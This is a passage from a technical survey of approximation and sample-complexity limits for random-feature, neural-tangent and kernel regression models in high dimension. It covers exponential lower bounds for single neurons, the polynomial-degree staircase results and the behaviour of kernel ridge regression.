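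The printed argument has a gap here. For each draw of the features some bias must fail, but that bias may differ between draws, whereas the theorems fix b\* in advance. The later proof by Kamath and colleagues avoids this problem by using the error averaged over draws.

### Removing the condition on the coefficients

The proof needs the limit on the coefficients because large coefficients can amplify tiny correlations. Suppose h is uncorrelated with a wave ψ_w. The features h and h + 10⁻²⁰ψ_w both have negligible correlation with ψ_w, yet 10²⁰ times their difference is exactly ψ_w. Yehudai and Shamir argued that the limit is reasonable in practice because efficient training generally can't reach exponentially large weights. They also conjectured that the bound holds without the limit.

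Kamath and colleagues proved that conjecture for a class of neurons that contains every ReLU neuron [⟨w, x⟩ + b]₊ with ‖w‖ at most a constant times d³ and |b| at most a constant times d⁴. If a distribution over feature maps is fixed before the target is known and achieves an expected squared error below some constant ε < 1/2 on every neuron in the class, then the feature map must have dimension exp(Ω(d)), however large the coefficients are. This means the dimension is at least exp(cd) for some constant c > 0.

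Their proof keeps the zigzag but then draws exponentially many random vectors w of length d, instead of bounding the correlation between the wave and one combination of features. With probability at least one half, all pairs of the corresponding waves are so weakly correlated that the dimension count for nearly orthogonal families applies. That count measures distance from the span of the features, which contains every combination of them, however large the coefficients.

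Kamath and colleagues go from waves back to neurons in the same way as before, but with explicit constants. They change the last coefficient of the zigzag from −2 to −1, so that the zigzag is flat beyond both ends. Each wave is then a combination of 6d² + 3 neurons, one of which supplies the constant. An error on the neurons can grow by a factor of about 144d⁴ on the wave. Scaling the neurons up by 14d² more than offsets this growth, and increases the length of the weight vector from d to 14d³ and the largest bias from 7d² to 98d⁴.

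This strengthens the second theorem rather than the first. For a given feature distribution, the second theorem guarantees that some neuron in the class is hard but does not identify it. If the features are also rotationally symmetric, the expected error depends on w only through its length, so the hard neuron remains equally hard when w is rotated to any direction. Its length and bias are still known only to lie within the stated range.

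### How steep the neuron has to be

The weight vector w\* has length d³, so for d = 100 the neuron's output changes by a million when the input moves one unit in the direction of w\*. Dividing a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by d³ divides its output by d³, so one can restate the theorem for a weight vector of length one. The squared error of 1/50 then becomes 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. For comparison, a unit-norm ReLU neuron without bias has a mean squared output of 1/2.

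So the theorem rules out an extremely accurate fit that uses moderate coefficients and fewer than exponentially many features. It still allows a fit to within one per cent with polynomially many features, and such fits exist for unit-norm neurons. Yehudai and Shamir point out this trade-off between weight length and accuracy. For weights of length αd, their argument gives hardness at a root-mean-square error of about α/(50d²).

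The same paper also shows that, on inputs in the unit ball, a wide two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent does almost as well as any polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients, provided the activation's Taylor series contains the relevant degrees. The required width grows like (12d)^(12k²), which is polynomial in d for fixed k but already a 48th power for quadratics. This positive result is compatible with the negative one because the guarantee does not cover a steep neuron, which takes a high-degree polynomial to approximate to constant error.

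What counts, then, is steepness relative to accuracy, and Hsu and colleagues worked out the dependence almost completely for inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. Let the target be L-Lipschitz and let ε be the allowed root-mean-square error. The number of random ReLU features needed in the worst case is

N = exp(Θ(min{ (L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2) })),

where Θ hides constant factors that differ between the upper and the lower bound. The output weights may have any size.

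The two terms are equal when L/ε is about √d, and beyond that point N is exponential in d. For a fixed ratio L/ε, N is a power of d whose exponent grows like L²/ε². A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length L is L-Lipschitz, so the upper bound covers it as long as its average output is at most L in absolute value. On the cube, a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a moderate bias therefore needs only polynomially many random features for any fixed accuracy. The neurons in the Yehudai and Shamir theorems have L/ε of about 7d³, far above √d.

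The lower bound on the number of features is a quarter of the number of d-dimensional integer vectors of length at most L/(18ε), and it grows quickly with L/ε. For d = 100 and L/ε = 18, there are 201 such vectors, so the bound is about 50 features. Doubling L/ε to 36 increases the number of vectors to 64,053,401 and the bound to about 16 million features.

The proof of the upper bound has three steps. A Lipschitz function has little mass at high frequencies, so cutting off its Fourier series at frequencies of length about 2L/ε introduces only a small error. Each remaining sine or cosine varies along only one direction, and it equals a weighted average of ReLUs pointing in that direction with random biases. A large enough random sample of ReLUs then approximates this average. The sampling distribution depends on L/ε and d but not on the target, so the ReLUs qualify as random features.

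"Near-matching" refers only to growth rates. The upper bound involves the square of the number of integer vectors of length up to 2L/ε. For d = 100 and L/ε = 18, that number exceeds 10¹⁰⁰, while the lower bound is 50. The growth rates are still enough to settle a question from Itay Safran, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who asked whether there is a 1-Lipschitz function that a three-layer network of polynomial size can represent but a two-layer network needs exponential width to approximate. For mean squared error on the cube, at any fixed accuracy, the answer is no, because random ReLU features of polynomial width can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function whose mean is at most one in absolute value.

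### Smooth and nonsmooth activations

Scaling a ReLU's weights leaves the shape of its kink unchanged. A smooth activation such as the arctangent is nearly linear over the range of the data when the weights are small, and nearly a step when they are large. Wu and Long (2022) studied how much this effect of weight scale matters in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks …*, using inputs uniform on the unit sphere.

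Their method uses an exact formula instead of searching for nearly orthogonal functions. It applies to the neurons σ(⟨v, x⟩) for all unit vectors v together. The relevant kernel is the infinite-width limit of RF, which is the average of σ(⟨v, x⟩) σ(⟨v, x′⟩) over uniformly random v.

If we fit each neuron as well as possible using the same N features and average the squared errors over v, the smallest average that any choice of features can achieve is the sum of all eigenvalues of this kernel after the N largest. This is principal component analysis applied to neurons, so the best N features are the leading eigenfunctions, and the error is the variance they leave out. On the sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and all degree-k polynomials orthogonal to those of lower degree share one eigenvalue. The smallest error for a given N therefore depends on how much of a neuron's squared norm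 comes from its high-degree components.

For a ReLU neuron, the mass falls off slowly with degree. Wu and Long prove that the average error is at least C · N^(−3/(d−1)), where C shrinks only polynomially as d grows. For a step function, the bound is of order N^(−1/(d−1))/d. With rotationally symmetric random features, every direction has the same expected error, so the bound holds for each individual neuron. It requires neither a bias nor a limit on the coefficients. Wu and Long found the earlier theorem "quite unsatisfying" because it required both. Weinan E and colleagues saw signs of the same difficulty in numerical experiments in 2019.

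The improvement also has limits. Wu and Long say a method suffers from the curse if its error stays above some inverse power of d until N is exponential in d, but an inverse power of d can be small. For the step function with N = 2^d, the lower bound on the error is of order 1/d, while the function has mass 1/2. Their high-dimensional statement for a single draw of features is also guaranteed only with probability at least an inverse power of d, whereas Yehudai and Shamir claim a probability close to one.

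With a smooth activation and weights of length one, the curse disappears. Write B_k for the largest absolute value of the activation's k-th derivative. The eigenvalue estimate of Wu and Long, multiplied by the roughly d^k/k! polynomials of degree k, bounds the mass at that degree by about

B_k² / (k! d^k).

Raising the degree by one multiplies the number of polynomials by a factor of order d and divides the remaining mass by a similar factor. If B_k grows no faster than k!, which is true for the sigmoid, the arctangent and the other common smooth activations, N well-chosen polynomials fit every such neuron with squared error at most a constant times d/N. In that case, fixed features are nearly as good as learned ones.

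This favors fixed features less than it seems to, because of the scale of the inputs. On a sphere of radius one, ⟨v, x⟩ is typically of size 1/√d, so a smooth activation is evaluated near zero, where it is nearly linear. If the inputs were rescaled to length √d, the same neuron would have weights of length 1/√d.

Lengthening the weights to r multiplies the k-th derivative by r^k and changes the estimate to B_k² (r²/d)^k / k!. The help from high dimension is gone once r reaches √d, which corresponds to unit weights on inputs of length √d. For the arctangent, Wu and Long establish bounds on both sides of this threshold. Their upper bound on the squared error is a constant times

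d⁴ r² N^(−min(1/2, 1/r²)).

For constant r this falls at a rate that does not depend on d. At r = √d the exponent is only 1/d, which is the cursed rate. For larger r there is a lower bound. If r = d^α with α between 1/2 and 1, some neurons keep an error of at least order d⁻³ until N reaches 2^(C d^(2α−1)), up to a power of d, where C depends on α. This is 2^(C√d) features for α = 3/4 and 2^(Cd) for α = 1. The term d^(2α−1) is the squared length of the weight vector when inputs are scaled to length √d. The exponent in the cube result of Hsu and colleagues similarly grows with L².

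For other smooth activations, the known threshold is less precise. Wu and Long prove that the curse returns once r exceeds some fixed power of d, for any activation that approaches a step or a ReLU when its input is scaled up. In their proof, a steep enough sigmoid is so close to a step function that features unable to fit the step cannot fit the sigmoid either. The power 1/2 is enough for the arctangent, but this is only conjectured for the other activations.

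The limited numerical evidence agrees with the arctangent theorem. Wu and Long computed the eigenvalue sums for the arctangent, the sigmoid and two smooth relatives of the ReLU (SiLU and softplus). With r fixed at 20, the error fell with N at about the same rate for every dimension from 40 to 320. With d fixed at 200, the error fell more slowly with N as r rose from 20 to 80.

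## Which polynomial degrees a given number of random features can fit

The exponential lower bounds for a single neuron require a very steep neuron or an extremely small error. For a target of ordinary steepness, the error depends on where the number of features N falls between successive powers of the dimension d. Ghorbani and colleagues proved a precise version of this for large d in a 2021 *Annals of Statistics* paper. For example, if N lies well between d² and d³, RF fits the parts of the target up to degree two and almost nothing of the rest. Fitting each further degree requires about d times as many features.

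### The theorems for RF and NT

The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the frozen weights wᵢ are independent and uniform on the unit sphere. The number of samples is infinite, so only the approximation error remains. We write f_low for the sum of the target's parts up to degree ℓ, and f_high for the sum of the rest.

Suppose N is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, with probability tending to one as d grows,

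error on f ≈ error on f_low + ‖f_high‖²,

where the two sides differ by at most a vanishing fraction of ‖f‖ · ‖f_high‖. The error therefore includes the entire mass above degree ℓ. If N is also much larger than d^ℓ, the error on f_low vanishes, and RF does as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ but no better. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had already shown in 2018 that RF can learn a degree-ℓ polynomial with d^(O(ℓ)) neurons. The newer theorem gives the exact exponent.

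The part of the theorem that limits what RF can fit requires only that σ(⟨w, x⟩) have a finite mean square, and the activation σ may change with d. The guarantee of a fit requires stronger assumptions. If σ does not change with d, it is enough for its Hermite coefficients to be nonzero at every degree from zero to ℓ.

An NT feature is the product of a coordinate xⱼ and σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), and multiplying by a coordinate can raise the degree by one. So when the number of neurons N is between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), NT fits polynomials up to degree ℓ + 1, one degree higher than RF. For example, in dimension d = 100, 1,000 neurons is d^1.5, so by this rule RF fits the linear part of the target and NT also fits the quadratic part.

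NT's advantage over RF disappears when both models have the same number of parameters, p. If p is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), either model can fit polynomials of degree up to ℓ. However, an RF prediction takes about d times as many operations as an NT prediction at equal p.

The conditions on the activation are stricter for NT. Its derivative σ′ must not grow too fast, although exponential growth is acceptable. The Hermite coefficients of σ′ must also satisfy a technical condition at two degrees of at least 2ℓ + 7, which keeps the Nd features from becoming nearly linearly dependent. Ghorbani and colleagues state that all common activations meet both requirements. To guarantee a fit, σ itself must have nonzero Hermite coefficients up to degree ℓ + 1. Plain ReLU, with its missing odd degrees, fails this last condition. (A remark in the paper names the even degrees instead, which contradicts the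 paper's own introduction.)

The theorems predict that the error, plotted against log p / log d, is a staircase that is flat between whole numbers and drops near each of them. They do not describe the drops themselves, where p is comparable to a whole-number power of d.

### One fixed target at a time

Both theorems hold for every target that is fixed before the weights are drawn. This is stronger than a worst-case bound over a class, which does not show whether any particular function is hard. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast their result with V. E. Maiorov's 1999 bounds for functions with r derivatives. For the worst such function, the error of the best network with N neurons lies between C₁(d) N^(−r/(d−1)) and C₂(d) N^(−r/(d−1)). Because the bounds do not specify how C₁ and C₂ depend on d, they give little information at, say, d = 100 and N = 10⁶.

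The result also shows that random neurons are no better than polynomials chosen without reference to the target. Replacing the N neurons with N polynomials from an orthonormal basis, where N is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), would again give an error of at least about ‖f_high‖² for a randomly oriented target.

Suppose the target f is a bounded, smooth, non-polynomial function of a fixed number of directions. If N stays strictly between two fixed powers of d, the error of RF and NT does not tend to zero as d grows. An ordinary two-layer network can approximate the same f as closely as desired with a number of neurons that does not grow with d, provided its first-layer weights lie in the span of those directions. This comparison covers only what the models can represent, and does not address whether gradient descent finds such weights.

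### Why random features miss the higher degrees

Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that the thresholds match a simple count of parameters against polynomials. The proof must also show that one particular polynomial does not happen to lie close to the span of the features.

Write σᵢ for the i-th feature, the function σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). The best combination of N features reduces the error from ‖f‖² to

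‖f‖² − Vᵀ U⁻¹ V,

where Vᵢ = ⟨f, σᵢ⟩ is the inner product of the target with the i-th feature and U is the N × N matrix of inner products between features. Parts of different degree are orthogonal, so both V and U split into a sum over degrees. Ghorbani and colleagues show that f_high adds almost nothing to the subtracted term. For this they need an upper bound on the inner products between f_high and the features, and a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of U.

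Let m_k be the activation's mass at degree k and D_k the number of independent polynomials of degree k on the sphere. The degree-k part of a random feature has mass m_k, and rotating the weight vector spreads this mass evenly over D_k dimensions. The feature's squared inner product with the target's degree-k part f₍k₎ therefore averages (m_k/D_k) ‖f₍k₎‖². The expected sum of the squared inner products of N features with f_high is at most N ‖f_high‖² times the largest value of m_k/D_k over degrees k > ℓ.

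The bound on U relies on the high-degree parts of different features being nearly orthogonal. For features i and j, the inner product of their degree-k parts is m_k Q_k, where Q_k is a Gegenbauer polynomial in ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ that equals 1 when i = j. For two independent weight vectors, the mean of Q_k² is 1/D_k. In dimension 100, the typical correlation between two features is therefore 1/√5049, or 0.014, for their quadratic parts and 0.0024 for their cubic parts.

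Many small correlations can still add up, so the proof must treat the matrix of Q_k values as a whole. Ghorbani and colleagues bound the trace of a high power of its off-diagonal part. This trace is a sum over closed walks from feature to feature. When a walk passes through a feature only once, averaging over that feature's weights merges two steps into one and contributes a factor of 1/D_k. Counting the walks shows that the off-diagonal part tends to zero in operator norm when N is somewhat smaller than d^k. For degrees 2ℓ + 3 and above, a cruder argument works because the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, about N²/D_k, is negligible.

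Above degree ℓ, then, U is close to the identity matrix times Σ m_k, summed over k > ℓ. The low-degree part of U has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it back can't lower the smallest eigenvalue. Dividing the bound on the inner products by the bound on the eigenvalue shows that N features capture at most a share of about

2N / D_(ℓ+1)

of the mass of f_high, with high probability. The numbers m_k have dropped out. An activation with more high-degree mass has larger inner products with f_high, but its features are also longer in those directions, and the two effects cancel. This is why the limit is the same for every activation.

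The plan is the same for NT, with Nd features in place of N. The captured share is at most a constant times Nd/D_(ℓ+2), which vanishes when N is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1). Bounding the smallest eigenvalue is harder because the d features that share a weight vector are not independent.

### Bounds for a given dimension

The theorems are asymptotic, but the symmetry of the weights also gives a bound with explicit constants. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the features. Averaged over the random weights, Π commutes with every rotation. On the sphere, an operator with this property multiplies all degree-k parts by one number, c_k, which here is the expected share of a degree-k target that the features capture. The projection has rank at most N, so the sum of c_k D_k over all degrees is at most N, and each c_k is at most N/D_k. For every fixed target,

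expected error ≥ Σ_k max(0, 1 − N/D_k) ‖f₍k₎‖².

This argument works for any activation with a finite mean square and, with Nd in place of N, for NT as well.

The barrier also applies to random features other than neurons. *Denoising Is Stein* (Wang, 2026) studies how to remove Gaussian noise from data with a hidden non-Gaussian component, a task central to diffusion models. Its result covers any random set of features whose distribution does not depend on the hidden directions, even if the coefficients depend on the data in any way. In one version of the problem, the clean data lie on a hidden subspace and a linear correction does not count towards the number of features. The first threshold is then d³/6 features, and later ones are d^J/J! for odd J. These approximate D_J when d is large. In dimension 100, d³/6 is about 167,000, and the exact D₃ is 171,600.

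The proof that RF does fit the low degrees is a sampling argument. If the activation has mass at every degree up to ℓ, one can write f_low as an average of α(w) σ(⟨w, x⟩) over random w, for a suitable function α. Now draw N weights and give the i-th neuron the coefficient α(wᵢ)/N. The resulting predictor has expected value f_low, and its variance falls like 1/N. Its expected squared error on f_low is at most

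(‖σ‖²/N) Σ_k (D_k/m_k) ‖f₍k₎‖², summed over k ≤ ℓ,

where ‖σ‖² is the activation's total mass. At high degrees the coefficients must be very large, which makes the average noisy and explains why N has to exceed D_k. An activation with little mass at some degree needs proportionally more neurons to guarantee a fit there.

### A ReLU neuron in dimension 100

Suppose the target is a single ReLU neuron max(⟨w, x⟩, 0) with a unit weight vector w. Its mean square is 1/2. In the large-d limit, degree zero contributes 1/(2π) to this mean square, degree one 1/4, degree two 1/(4π) and degree four 1/(48π), while degree three contributes nothing. The error is therefore 0.091 after fitting all degrees up to one, 0.011 up to two and 0.0046 up to four. On the sphere in dimension 100, the exact errors are slightly lower, at 0.090, 0.0109 and 0.0044.

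The neuron has no cubic part, so there is no step at d³. In dimension 100, the plateau after degree two should therefore extend from several thousand features (D₂ = 5,049) to several million (D₄ = 4,416,225).

We can check this with the two explicit bounds. When the features are also ReLU neurons, the target and the activation have the same mass at each degree, which simplifies the upper bound. The expected error is then at most the mass above degree ℓ plus (D₀ + D₁ + …)/(2N), where the sum covers the degrees up to ℓ at which the neuron has mass. The last column below gives this bound with the ℓ that minimizes it for each N.

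| Number of features N | Expected error at least | Expected error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0109 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.0107 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0135 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0111 |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 features, the bounds allow either a partial or an almost complete quadratic fit. At a million features, the error must be close to the plateau. The lower bound falls only from 0.0109 to 0.0094 between 10,000 and a million features, which shows how flat the plateau is.

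At the plateau, only about 2% of the neuron's mass remains unfitted. For a purely cubic function of one direction in dimension 100, the expected error of RF with N features is at least a fraction 1 − N/171,600 of the function's mass, so with 10,000 features it is at least 94%.

### Simulations

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the predictions on two polynomial targets without label noise. The quadratic target is the sum of xᵢ² over the first half of the coordinates minus the same sum over the second half, and the cubic target is the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. They used shifted ReLU neurons, fitted the coefficients by least squares, and measured the error on 1,500 new inputs relative to that of a constant prediction.

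RF did not meaningfully beat the constant predictor on the quadratic target in dimensions 20, 30, 50 or 100, even with many samples. NT did beat it in dimensions 30 and 50, and its error appeared to fall towards zero as the sample grew. On the cubic target, NT failed too. These results match the prediction that, for N between d and d², RF can fit polynomials only up to degree one and NT only up to degree two.

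In the lower dimensions, the error of RF was slightly below the baseline, possibly because there are few quadratic polynomials to fit. For d = 30 there are only 464 independent ones, so the 240 neurons in one experiment could capture a noticeable part of the target. For d = 100 there are 5,049, and according to Ghorbani and colleagues, the error stops falling below the baseline at about that dimension.

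The error also showed the double-descent peak. Ridge regression lowered this peak but did not reduce the error for large samples. This agrees with the theory, since a penalty on the coefficients cannot add functions to the span of the features.

To show that a network of similar size can represent the cubic target, the researchers placed each first-layer weight vector along a randomly chosen coordinate axis, with a random length. These neurons suit the target well because it is a sum of functions of single coordinates. The researchers fitted only the output weights, and the error fell far below the baseline in dimensions 30 and 50. This model also has frozen random features, but their distribution depends on knowledge of the target, so the experiment does not show whether training would find those weights.

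### No fixed power of d, or exponentially many

The ReLU neuron has some mass above any given degree, so the error of RF does not go to zero as d grows if the number of features is a fixed power of d. With d¹⁰ features, for example, an error of about 0.001 remains. But some power of d is enough to reach any accuracy fixed in advance, so reaching it does not take exponentially many features.

The required power of d grows moderately as the accuracy increases. The neuron's Hermite coefficients imply that the mass above degree ℓ is about 0.042 ℓ^(−3/2) for large ℓ, so a squared error of η requires a degree of about (0.042/η)^(2/3). Reducing the error to 0.0005, a thousandth of the neuron's mass, requires degree 20 in the large-d limit, so the number of features must grow like d²⁰. This polynomial rate is of little practical help, since in dimension 100 degree six alone has 1.6 billion independent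 polynomials.

For the worst 1-Lipschitz target on the cube, the bounds of Hsu and colleagues give a power that grows faster, like 1/η. The power is lower for smoother classes. For periodic functions with s square-integrable derivatives and a Sobolev norm (which measures the size of the function and those derivatives) of at most γ, they find a power of order (γ²/η)^(1/s), for fixed s.

The number of random features needed to fit a sine wave can grow from polynomial to exponential in d as its frequency r increases. With Gaussian inputs, the target sin(r⟨w, x⟩) has mass r^(2k) e^(−r²)/k! at each odd degree k, and most of this mass lies at degrees near r². For r = 3, RF needs more than about d⁹ features to capture more than half of the mass. If r grows like √d, the relevant degrees grow like d, and the number of polynomials at those degrees is exponential in d.

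The staircase theorems keep ℓ fixed while d grows, so they do not cover that second regime. Yehudai and Shamir's steep neuron falls in it, because no polynomial of fixed degree fits the neuron accurately enough as d grows. The staircase theorems and the exponential bounds do not imply each other. The staircase theorems give the error for every fixed target when N is a power of d. The exponential bounds apply when the steepness or accuracy changes with d, or when one set of features must fit every function in a very large class, such as all 2^d parities.

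## How many samples kernel regression needs

With unlimited data, the number of random features N determines which polynomial degrees RF can fit. If N is unlimited instead, RF becomes a kernel method, and the number of training samples n limits the degree in the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues proved this for any rotationally invariant kernel and every method that minimizes a training loss plus a penalty on the norm. The proof is a few lines long because it reuses their theorem on random features.

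### Training inputs in the role of random weights

Suppose again that the inputs are independent and uniform on the sphere of radius √d. Every rotationally invariant kernel on this sphere has the form K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d). The kernel predictor is then an RF model with n neurons, weights wᵢ = xᵢ/√d and activation σ(t) = h(t/√d). The weights are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, as the theorem on random features requires, and the theorem allows the activation to depend on d.

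Therefore, if n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, no choice of the predictor's n coefficients brings the error noticeably below ‖f_high‖², the squared norm of the target's component above degree ℓ. This holds with probability tending to one as d grows.

The explicit bound for a given dimension carries over too, with n in place of N. For every fixed target and every rotationally invariant kernel, the expected error is at least a fraction 1 − n/D_k of the target's mass at degree k, summed over the degrees with D_k > n. (D_k is again the number of independent polynomials of degree k on the sphere.)

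Ghorbani and colleagues give the example f(x) = x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on only one coordinate. On the sphere it is almost purely cubic, and in dimension 100 the linear part has less than 0.1% of the mass. No kernel method of this kind beats the constant predictor on it until n is close to d³. In dimension 100, D₃ is 171,600, so reducing the expected error to 10% of the target's mass takes at least 154,000 samples. In dimension 1,000 it takes at least 150 million.

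### Why ridge regression needs almost no penalty

Kernel ridge regression attains this limit. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that when n is much larger than d^ℓ log d and at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), its test error is ‖f_high‖², up to a vanishing fraction of (‖f‖² + noise variance). The result requires the kernel to put enough weight on every degree up to ℓ. A fixed smooth function h meets this condition if its derivatives at zero, up to order ℓ, are positive.

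The penalty can be anything from almost zero up to a threshold, which is surprising when the labels are noisy. To see why, split the kernel by degree:

K(x, x′) = Σ_k m_k Q_k(⟨x, x′⟩), with m_k ≥ 0.

Here Q_k is the same Gegenbauer polynomial as in the proof for random features, now applied to pairs of inputs. If K is the infinite-width limit of RF, m_k is the activation's mass at degree k. For the exponential kernel exp(⟨x, x′⟩/d), m_k is close to 1/k!.

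In the n × n kernel matrix **K**, the part of degree k has m_k on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere. When n is well below d^(ℓ+1), the tiny entries above degree ℓ have no noticeable combined effect, and

**K** ≈ **K**_low + m_high I,

where **K**_low collects the degrees up to ℓ and m_high is the sum of the m_k above ℓ. KRR inverts **K** + λnI. The high degrees of the kernel therefore act as a built-in penalty of size m_high, which remains even when λ is zero.

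This also gives an estimate of how much of each degree KRR recovers. It multiplies a degree-k component of the target by roughly

(n m_k/D_k) / (n m_k/D_k + m_high + λn).

For the exponential kernel in dimension 100 with λ = 0 and 30,000 samples, m_high is about 0.22. The sample size lies between D₂ = 5,049 and D₃ = 171,600, and KRR keeps 99.9% of a linear component, about 93% of a quadratic one and about 12% of a cubic one. As d grows with n strictly between d² and d³, these shares tend to 100%, 100% and 0%. In *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove a general version of this result, in which KRR on n samples behaves like KRR with infinite data and a larger penalty.

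Fitting the noise adds little to the test error, for a related reason. To match the noise in one label yᵢ, the predictor adds a multiple of the high-degree part of K(·, xᵢ). This function is a spike, with height m_high at xᵢ but typical size d^(−(ℓ+1)/2) at a new input. Together the n spikes contribute a mean square of order n/d^(ℓ+1), which tends to zero. The noise also affects the low-degree part of the fit, which adds about D_ℓ/n times the noise variance to the error, and this also tends to zero.

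A small training error is weak evidence of a small test error. Ghorbani and colleagues bound the training error, to leading order, by the mean square of the labels times (λn/(λn + m_high))². If λn is a tenth of m_high, the bound is less than 1% of the labels' mean square, while the test error can be as large as the target's mean square. Mei and colleagues extend the result to λ = 0 and conclude that, to leading order, no kernel method has a lower test error than the smallest-norm function that fits all the data exactly.

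### Depth and rotational invariance

The same lower bound applies to deeper fully connected networks as long as training stays lazy. Let W be the first weight matrix, with independent centred Gaussian entries of equal variance, and let S be a rotation. The network depends on its input only through Wx, and WS has the same distribution as W, so rotating two inputs together affects the kernel in the same way as redrawing the first layer. The derivatives with respect to W contribute an extra factor ⟨x, x′⟩, which rotation preserves. At infinite width the tangent kernel equals its average over the random weights, so it is rotationally invariant at every depth. Depth changes the m_k, but the lower bound does not depend on them.

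At finite width the tangent kernel depends on the random initial weights, but the explicit bound still holds because its proof requires only that rotating the weights and the training inputs together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. So in dimension 100, the linearization of a fully connected network of any depth and width needs the same 154,000 samples to learn x₁³ − 3x₁, provided the network's output is zero at initialization. This argument does not cover convolutional networks, because their filters act on patches of neighbouring coordinates, which a general rotation does not preserve.

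The sharp theorem assumes inputs uniform on a sphere. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) show that the barrier persists for many other distributions, so the kernel's symmetry matters more than the data's. The input coordinates can be independent and either Gaussian or drawn from any bounded distribution with mean zero and variance one. They can also be correlated, with an effective dimension in place of d. The result covers the Gaussian, Laplace and exponential kernels and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth.

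The proof Taylor-expands the kernel. For a fresh input x, the numbers ⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d are all of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the degree-j term is of order d^(−j/2). Once j exceeds 2 log n / log d, this term is smaller than 1/n. Even its sum over all n training points is then negligible, which leaves only a polynomial of bounded degree.

This argument gives a looser bound on the degree than the sharp proof because it treats the n small terms as if they all pointed in the same direction, while the sharp proof uses the fact that they are nearly orthogonal. For n = d^2.2 and inputs on a sphere, Donhauser and colleagues can rule out only degrees above four, while the true limit for uniform inputs is two. For inputs of varying length, the kernel also depends on ‖x‖², and they can rule out only degrees above eight.

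In simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with the Laplace kernel, the error on 2x₁³ fell in steps as the dimension shrank relative to the sample size, first to the error of the best linear fit and later towards zero. Curves for different sample sizes already coincided at about 50 dimensions and 2,000 samples. Rescaling the inputs inside the kernel did not remove the barrier to learning more than a low-degree polynomial. Donhauser and colleagues prove that this barrier remains for the Laplace kernel and several others even in the limit where the kernel becomes infinitely wide.

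Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai proved that kernel interpolation can succeed in high dimension. Their theorem appears to conflict with these results, but it assumes that the target's norm in the kernel's function space stays bounded as d grows. On the sphere, a degree-k function of mass one has squared norm D_k/m_k. With a fixed kernel function h, the squared norm grows in proportion to d even for the target x₁, and like d³ for a cubic target.

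### Finite features and finite samples together

In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when the number of features N and the number of samples n are both finite, the smaller one determines the degree of polynomial the model can learn. Mei and colleagues proved this in 2021 for inputs uniform on the sphere or on the sign vectors {−1, 1}^d. They assume that n and N each lie strictly between consecutive powers of d and differ by at least a factor of d^δ, and that the activation has nonzero Hermite coefficients up to the degree that the larger of n and N would allow. If min(n, N) is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), ridge regression on the N random features then has test error ‖f_high‖², up to vanishing terms, even with zero penalty.

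The underlying theorem is more general and uses the kernel's eigenfunctions in place of polynomials. It requires the leading eigenfunctions to be spread out, so that a few unusual inputs do not account for most of their mass. It also requires a gap in the kernel's eigenvalues between the components that n samples can resolve and those they cannot. On the sphere, this gap exists because the eigenvalue m_k/D_k drops by a factor of order d from one degree to the next.

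Mei and colleagues illustrated the rule in dimension 50 with a fourth-degree polynomial of a single direction, with mass 0.4 at each of degrees one and two, and 0.1 at each of degrees three and four. They fitted shifted ReLU features by smallest-norm interpolation of noiseless labels. Exchanging the number of samples n and the number of features N made no visible difference to the plotted error, which stayed clearly above zero even when both were near d³ = 125,000. This is consistent with the explicit bound, since D₄ is 291,550 in dimension 50, so at least 0.057 of the mass must remain.

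For a given sample size, it therefore helps to use somewhat more features than samples, but adding still more makes little difference. Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco had found that about √n log n features suffice for an error of order 1/√n. Their guarantee assumes a fixed dimension d and targets of bounded norm, and its constant may depend on d. In high dimension, where the norm of even a linear target grows, the guarantee does not determine how the number of features N should compare with n.

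The rule doesn't cover N close to n or sample sizes close to a whole power of d. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) calculated the error for both cases in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*. When N is close to n, the matrix of feature values on the training data is almost square and nearly singular, which causes the double-descent peak. The peak grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero.

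Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, had already worked out what KRR does when n is comparable to D_ℓ. Write ν for the variance of the label noise. Then

error ≈ B ‖f₍ℓ₎‖² + V (‖f_high‖² + ν) + ‖f_high‖².

B is the share of the degree-ℓ part that KRR has not fitted, and it falls from one to zero as n/D_ℓ grows. V measures how much noise gets into the prediction, and it is largest at n = D_ℓ. The part of the target above degree ℓ counts as noise, so the error can peak even when the labels are exact. Both factors depend only on n/D_ℓ and the ratio ζ = (m_high + λn)/m_ℓ.

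Misiakiewicz shows that the problem is equivalent to linear regression with Gaussian inputs, for which standard formulas give B and V. For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 2 and no penalty, ζ is 0.44. At n = D₂ this gives B = 0.31 and V = 0.38, so the transition is fairly smooth. With ζ = 0.01, B would be 0.05 and V would be 4.5, and noise could make the error larger than that of predicting zero. The formulas at both transitions hold for typical targets, whose high-degree coefficients are random. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the formulas hold for every fixed target.

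### Are kernels to blame?

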